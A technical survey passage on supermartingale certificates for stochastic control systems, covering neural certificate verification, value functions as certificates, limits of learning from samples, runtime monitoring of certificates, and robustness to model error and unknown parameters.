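For the landing drone, W rises by 0.34 per metre everywhere, and each step multiplies V by 0.989 on average. The check then succeeds with a mesh of 0.017 metres, about 600 times coarser than before.

### Continuous time and whole cells

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* replaces the grid points with cells that cover the state space. Interval arithmetic bounds V and its expected rate of change over each whole cell, so the check needs no Lipschitz margin. If a cell fails, the program divides only that cell into smaller ones and checks those.

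Brownian noise also removes the need to divide up the disturbance. For a single variable with average velocity f and noise strength g, the expected rate of change of V is

f V′ + ½ g² V″,

which already includes the average over the noise. In return, V must have a second derivative, which rules out networks made of max(0, y) neurons. The bounds on V″ are also loose, so many cells need dividing.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* reports certificates for two systems, each with two variables and a fixed policy. For a pendulum, the loop needed about three checks of candidate certificates, averaging 15 seconds each. For geometric Brownian motion, whose noise is proportional to the state, it needed about eleven checks of 21 seconds each.

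The paper describes both as certificates for reaching the target, avoiding the unsafe set and then staying in the target. The claim about staying cannot be right for the pendulum, because Brownian noise of constant strength acts on its angular velocity, so it almost surely leaves any bounded target at some point. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the balance point, which is not true of this pendulum. The reach-avoid claim does not depend on that assumption.

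### Proofs built into training

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the learner and the verifier. Its loss adds up the worst possible violation in each cell, computed by interval arithmetic, instead of the violations at sampled states. If the loss reaches zero, this proves that no state in any cell violates a condition. During training, the program periodically splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions with a margin.

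Kong and colleagues compared this method with the continuous-time method above, dropping the latter's requirement to stay in the target. Each certificate had to prove a reach-avoid probability of 0.95. For geometric Brownian motion with two variables, the new method needed 607 cells and the older one needed 92,911. With three variables, the older method ran out of memory at 434,186 cells, while the new one finished in 11 minutes with 7,319 cells. On the pendulum, the new method used fewer cells but took 423 seconds instead of 129.

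Computation time still rises steeply with the number of variables. Geometric Brownian motion took 71 minutes with four variables and 32 hours with five. If a sixth variable increased the time by the same factor, it would take about five weeks.

The method can also train the policy. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems, including a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system and a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight. They recommend starting from pre-trained networks and raising the required probability in small steps.

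The table compares the experiments that report running times. The computers differed, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Source | System | Variables | Noise | Policy | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | linear system | 2 | triangular | fixed | reach | 559 s |
| Lechner and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | triangular | fixed | reach | 176 s |
| Ansaripour and colleagues | linear system | 2 | triangular | trained | recurrence | 3,660 s |
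| Ansaripour and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | triangular | trained | recurrence | 2,619 s |
| *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* | pendulum | 2 | Brownian | fixed | reach-avoid | about 3 checks of 15 s |
| Kong and colleagues | geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Brownian | fixed | reach-avoid, 0.95 | 114,282 s |
| Kong and colleagues | Lorenz system | 3 | Brownian | trained | reach-avoid, 0.95 | 14,176 s |
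| Kong and colleagues | tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Brownian | trained | reach-avoid, 0.95 | 82,071 s |

The largest of these systems with a complete proof has five variables, and the largest for which the program also trained the policy has three. The five-variable system is easy because its average motion is linear. Kong and colleagues chose it because they could add variables without changing its structure. A typical quadcopter model has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

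Kong and colleagues do handle ten variables, but with a weaker guarantee. They train V in the usual way and then adjust only its last layer so that the conditions hold at a million randomly chosen states. This takes about 94 seconds. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a region covering at most 0.013 per cent of the state space. The reach-avoid probability follows only if the conditions also hold in that region.

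In ten dimensions, such a region can be wide. A cube with sides 41 per cent as long as those of the state space takes up only 0.013 per cent of the space's volume. The guarantee does not rule out that a system enters such a cube and never leaves.

### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning methods already learn a function of the state that resembles a certificate. To improve a policy, they estimate its value function J(x), the expected discounted total reward when the policy starts in state x. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues prove that if a policy satisfies a requirement, its value function under a suitable reward can be turned into a Streett supermartingale for that requirement.

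Recurrence is the simplest case. Let the reward be 1 for each step in the target T and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor γ below 1. J is then at most 1/(1 − γ), so the function

V(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − J(x)

is nonnegative. A state outside T earns no reward, so there J(x) = γ E[J(next state)]. On average J therefore rises by (1 − γ) E[J(next state)] in one step, and V falls by the same amount.

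To find a lower bound on this fall, suppose that the system reaches T after k steps. It then earns at least 1 on arrival, which is worth γᵏ⁻¹ as seen from the next state. If the mean arrival time is at most H, the average of γᵏ⁻¹ is at least γ^(H−1), by Jensen's inequality. At every state outside T, V thus falls by at least

(1 − γ) γ^(H−1).

For H = 100, the margin is largest at γ = 0.99, where it is about 0.0037. V can be as large as 100, so a network that approximates it has to be very accurate. If the network's error can reach 0.002 in either direction, the computed fall can be wrong by 0.004, which is more than the margin.

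For a general Streett pair (A, B), the system also earns 1 in the largest absorbing set that contains no states of A or B. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The designer knows an absorbing set I that contains the starting states.
- From every state in I, the system almost surely reaches a rewarded state.
- From every state in I that is in A but not in B, the mean time to do so is at most H.

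If the rewarded set is absorbing, the margin is much larger. A system that enters the set receives a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). This raises the margin to γ^(H−1), or 0.37 in the example above.

Abate and colleagues state that the second assumption is equivalent to satisfying the pair almost surely from every state in I. This equivalence holds for finite systems but fails for some infinite ones. For example, the gambler in the lending casino is almost surely solvent only finitely often, but has some chance of recovering from any debt, so no set of debts is absorbing. The gambler therefore never earns a reward, J is zero everywhere, and V never falls.

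It is often hard to find the absorbing sets that this reward requires. A second design needs only A and B. It pays a reward r_B in B, charges a penalty r_A in the rest of A, and discounts only at those states. The expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B must be at most H, and the reward must be large enough compared with the penalty:

r_B / r_A ≥ (γ^(−H−1) − 1)/(1 − γ).

The margin is r_A γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, a ratio of 8.4 is enough for H = 7, but H = 100 requires about 176.

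The experiments use a 20-by-20 grid world with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues took one policy that satisfies it almost surely and one that does not. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. All eight good policies produced valid certificates with both rewards, and all eight bad policies failed the check. The bad policies satisfied their requirements with probabilities between 2 and 83 per cent, according to PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities for finite systems.

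These tests confirm the theorem only on finite systems, which older methods could already handle. Abate and colleagues have not yet tried it with neural networks or continuous states. They know of no method that learns certificates for all ω-regular properties from data, and they see value functions as a way to build one.

Such a method would still need a verifier. The conditions on V don't depend on how V was found, so if V passes the check, the policy has the property even if nobody has confirmed the theorem's assumptions. If V fails, the cause may be the policy, an unbounded mean time, or an inaccurate network. How to tell these causes apart is an open question.

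### What samples alone cannot settle

All the verifiers above use a known model of the system. Reinforcement learning often has no model and learns only from trial runs. For properties of infinite trajectories, no fixed number of trial runs is always enough to find a good policy.

Suppose a robot must press a red or a green button at every step. Each press of one button has probability ε of sending the robot to its dock, and each press of the other has the same probability of locking it in a closet. Most presses do nothing, and the robot cannot leave the dock or the closet once it is there. The robot reaches the dock with probability one if it always presses the button that can send it there, however small ε is, and never reaches it if it always presses the other.

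If ε is one in a billion and the learner tries a million presses, then with a probability of 99.9 per cent nothing happens. The data are then the same whichever button is the right one, so the learner has to choose a policy without knowing which button is right. For any policy, the first press with an effect leads to the dock in one case and to the closet in the other, so the policy's probabilities of success in the two cases add up to 1. In at least one case, the policy therefore succeeds with probability at most one half, while the best policy succeeds with probability one. More presses don't solve the problem, because ε could be smaller still.

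This example covers all five properties. A robot that reaches the dock also stays there, keeps visiting it, approaches it and remains outside the closet forever.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has to dock within 1,000 steps and ε is one in a billion, even the right button succeeds only about one time in a million, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of docking. If ε is large enough to matter within 1,000 steps, its effects soon show up in the data. Discounting has a similar effect, since a learner can come close to the best discounted reward while pressing the wrong button forever.

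The margin of the value-function certificate shrinks for the same reason. With the right button, the mean time to reach the dock is 1/ε, or a billion steps. With γ = 0.99, the margin is far too small to distinguish from zero on any computer.

Akshay and colleagues' remedy, a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, also works here. If ε is known to be at least one in a thousand, pressing one button 7,000 times will reveal its effect with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent.

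## What trials and monitoring can show, and what a wrong model does

Many policies go into service without a certificate, and recordings are the only evidence about them. Every recording is finite, but the five properties concern infinite trajectories.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) work out when a finite recording is enough to tell whether a run has a property. The recording confirms the property if every possible continuation has it, and refutes it if none does.

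The finite beginning of a run can prove reach and disprove remain, but it cannot prove or disprove recurrence or reach-and-remain. It cannot settle asymptotic approach either, because the distance to the goal might shrink to zero after the observed part or stay at 1 metre.

| Property | Can a recording confirm it? | Can a recording refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach T | yes, when the system enters T | no |
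| Remain in S | no | yes, when the system leaves S |
| Reach-and-remain in T | no | no |
| Recurrence of T | no | no |
| Approach to A | no | no |

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors that output "true", "false" or "unknown" as a run unfolds. If anything can happen next, such a monitor outputs "unknown" forever for the last three properties. A model of the system rules out some continuations, so given a proof that T is absorbing, a single entry into T confirms reach-and-remain. A deadline also helps, because a recording can refute "returns to the dock within every 200 steps" but not "returns infinitely often".

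### Repeated trials

Trials can estimate the probability of anything that a run of fixed length decides, such as "reaches T within 500 steps without a collision". Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

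Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of 3, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3 per cent. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 series of 1,000 runs would have no failures.

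*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to test policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. With k failures, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5 per cent probability. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.47 per cent.

No number of runs brings the bound on the failure probability to zero, so trials can't establish that a property holds with probability one. Even establishing a high probability takes many runs. The landing drone needs a success rate of 0.99999 to make 1,000 safe landings in a row, and showing that rate takes about 300,000 landings without a failure.

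The bound also applies only to the length of run that was tested. Suppose a robot breaks down with probability one in a million at each step. It has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each without a breakdown. If it does, the tester reports a failure probability below 0.3 per cent, which is correct because the true figure is 0.1 per cent per run. But if the robot is left running indefinitely, it will almost surely break down.

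GS and colleagues draw a new random starting state for every run, which makes the runs independent but also makes the result an average over starting states. A policy that always fails from 0.2 per cent of the starting states and never from the others would therefore meet the bound of 0.3 per cent. The certificates in earlier sections cover each permitted starting state individually.

A policy can avoid all safety violations by ending each run immediately, so GS and colleagues count a run as failed if it breaks the safety limit or misses its goal. They repeat the trials at many levels of added sensor and motor noise, and map the levels at which the policy passes. If they test 100 levels and compute a bound with 90 per cent confidence at each, up to ten of the bounds may be wrong on average, unless the tester makes each one stricter.

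For finite Markov chains, simulation can also test properties that have no fixed time limit. Such a chain almost surely ends up in a bottom component, which determines whether recurrence and reach-and-remain hold. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives a method that stops each simulated run when it has very probably entered a bottom component. The method requires only one fact about the chain, its smallest transition probability. As with the robot's two buttons, a known minimum limits how long a possible transition is likely to go unseen. A drone whose position is a real number generally has no smallest transition probability, so the method does not apply to it.

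### Monitoring a certificate during a run

A recording can provide evidence against a certificate for recurrence, because the certificate's conditions concern single steps, but it cannot refute recurrence itself. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of the certificate that runs while the system is in use.

Their monitor observes the state at regular intervals along one trajectory. It has the certificate V and knows how much drift V's conditions allow, but it does not know the true dynamics. A single rise in V means little, since noise causes rises even when the certificate is valid. The monitor therefore bets against the certificate, starting with a wealth of 1:

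1. Choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only the observations so far.
2. Observe the next state. Take the change in V and subtract the allowed drift.
3. Divide the result by the largest loss possible in that step. This gives a score W that is never below −1.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λW.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ.

If the drift condition holds, W is at most zero on average, whatever has happened before. The wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale, so by the maximal inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5 per cent over the whole run, however long it lasts and however the stakes are chosen.

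Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forwards or, with probability 1/4, slips back by 0.01. If V is the distance, it falls by 0.005 per step on average. In their scoring, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step −1/4. At a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to one half, the wealth typically grows by about 10 per cent per step and rises from 1 to 20 in about 32 steps.

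An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but the property may still hold. If the robot slips with probability 0.45 on the steepest part of the slope, V falls there by only 0.001 per step. This is too small a decrease to meet the condition the monitor tests, but the robot still reaches its target, and V still proves that it does, with a smaller margin.

Now suppose the slope peaks at a slip probability of 0.75. The robot still arrives almost surely, because each step has at least a 1/4 chance of going forwards and the robot tends to move forwards everywhere off the slope. But crossing the slope takes more than 10⁴⁵ steps on average, so the property has no practical value and an operator would certainly want the alarm.

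Silence is weaker evidence than an alarm. The monitor tests the condition only in states that the system visits, and small violations take a long time to show. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that, if the average score is at least e at every observation and no score exceeds 1, an alarm follows with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/e²) · ln(1/(δργ))

observations. Here ρ is the capital of a bettor that stakes e/2 throughout. With ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this is about 4,200 observations for e = 0.1 and 424,000 for e = 0.01.

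The experiments compare three ways of choosing the stake from past scores: weighting them all equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from nearby states. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 that had an alarm. If at least half did, it also gives the median delay in brackets, measured in observations.

| Change to the system | All scores equally | Recent scores | Nearby states |
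|---|---|---|---|
| Heated building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heated building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails only in some regions. A monitor that averages over all regions does not detect this, because V falls fast enough elsewhere to mask it. The linear controller violates the condition at every step, but at 5 per cent the effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

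Giacobbe and colleagues also changed the dynamics for 16 learned controllers with neural certificates. When they tested only whether V rises on average, the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs, and the other two did so in about 11 per cent.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A certificate proves a property of the closed loop as modelled. How much a small model error matters depends on the property and on how much margin the proof leaves.

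Take a random walk on the nonnegative integers that starts at 1 and steps up with probability p and down otherwise. Let q be the probability that it ever reaches 0. The reasoning used for the symmetric walk now gives

q = (1 − p) + pq².

The solutions are 1 and (1 − p)/p, and q is the smaller of them. At p = 0.50, the walk reaches 0 with probability one. At p = 0.51, the probability from a start at 1 is 49/51, or about 0.96. It falls as the starting distance grows, because the walk has to come down one level at a time, and from 100 it is only 1.8 per cent. Even 10,000 recorded steps would not reliably distinguish these two walks, because they determine p only to within about 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence.

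Adding the wall at 1,000 from the earlier example would make the system finite and restore the almost-sure claim for both values of p. But the average time to reach 0 from 1 would be 1,999 steps for p = 0.50 and about 10¹⁹ steps for p = 0.51.

The walk at p = 0.50 is fragile because it has no drift towards 0. If the model had p = 0.45, V(x) = x would fall by 0.1 per step on average, and it would remain a ranking supermartingale as long as the true p was below 0.50 by a fixed amount. More generally, suppose V has Lipschitz constant L and the model's error moves the next state by at most e. The expected next value of V is then off by at most Le, so a ranking supermartingale that falls by more than Le per step on average under the model still proves that the real system reaches its target. Designers can require this larger fall when they search for V.

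A guarantee of remaining in a set needs a margin on the range of the noise. For example, the drone that halves its error remains in its target T, the region |x| ≤ 0.3, with probability one if it starts there and no gust exceeds 0.15 metres.

If gusts are uniform up to 0.16 instead, that probability drops to zero. Yet in the long run the drone is outside T for only about one step in 870,000, or about one second in ten days at one step per second.

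If gusts were uniform up to 0.16, a recording would soon include one above 0.15, since about one in sixteen is that strong. But gusts that strong might instead occur once in a million steps, and a long recording could then easily miss them. Proving the property for a wider range than the recorded one is therefore safer. A proof that works for every gust up to 0.15 also covers a drone whose gusts never exceed 0.1.

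### Verifying the mean action and deploying samples

If the deployed controller samples its actions, a proof about the simpler loop that always takes the policy's mean action does not cover the deployed system.

For the drone, let the mean action be −0.5x, let gusts be uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], and let V(x) = x². With the mean action, V falls by 0.064 on average at the edge of T, and by more outside T. Sampling the action with standard deviation s adds s² to the expected next value of V. For s = 0.3 this adds 0.09, so V rises on average at the edge and is no longer a certificate. The drone still reaches T almost surely, but this needs another proof. Reach-and-remain, however, is false for every s above zero, as it is under Gaussian gusts.

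Averaging a policy's actions can also make the policy look worse than it is. The two robots in the corridor each toss a coin to decide whether to step left or right. The average of those two steps is no sidestep, so if both robots take the mean action, they never get past each other.

One remedy is to include the policy's random sampling of actions when computing the drift. Another is to check the drift condition for every action the policy might take. If V does not rise on average under any single action, it does not rise on average under any random mixture of them.

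### Certificates for a range of models

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, prove properties for all values of an unknown parameter θ in a given range. They add θ to the state as a coordinate that never changes, and look for a certificate V(x, θ) whose conditions hold for every permitted θ. Any of the usual certificates can then cover a whole family of models.

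Their example is a walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90. At each step it moves by

a + θ + r,

where a is an action between 0 and 0.6, θ is unknown, and r is uniform on [−0.75, 0.25]. (A second parameter, which scales r, is fixed at 1 here.) For θ between 0.25 and 0.5, their program chose a = 0.6 and found V = 0.5θ − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴x. This is a valid certificate for reaching the target, but it falls extremely slowly. For θ = 0.25, the usual bound on the average arrival time is about 6 × 10¹² steps, although the walk moves up by 0.6 per step on average and needs about 150.

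The paper's safety example does not hold for the walk as printed. It is meant to show that, for θ between −0.25 and −0.125, every policy stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. With a = 0.6, the walk moves up by at least 0.1 per step on average. The proposed V grows with x, so it rises where it must not, and the walk passes 90 with probability above 0.99. The formula may contain a misprint.

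The program sorts a range of parameters by splitting it into boxes and trying to prove, for each box, either that some policy succeeds or that every policy fails. It splits undecided boxes further. On each of three variants of the walk, the faster of two solvers sorted 85 per cent of the range in under two and a half minutes. When Mallik and Žikelić asked for 87.5 per cent, both solvers reached the 15-minute time limit on one variant without finishing.

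Such a proof has two limits when applied to a deployed controller. First, the policy can depend on θ, so proving that a suitable policy exists for every friction coefficient is of little use if the controller cannot measure friction. This does not matter in the example, because the policy always picks 0.6. Second, the proof assumes that θ stays constant during a run, so it does not cover friction that changes as parts wear unless the designer models the change separately.

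When the noise distribution is unknown, a planner can estimate it from samples and allow for the error. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) does this for motion planning. Each call to its estimator returns a radius of uncertainty and an upper bound on the probability outside the region the estimate covers. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian of known scale, the probability that both numbers are below any chosen tolerance tends to one as later calls use more samples. Both may still be above zero after any finite number of samples. If the probability outside the region is up to 0.0001 at each step, it adds at most 1 per cent to the chance of failure over a 100-step plan, but over an infinite run failure can become certain.
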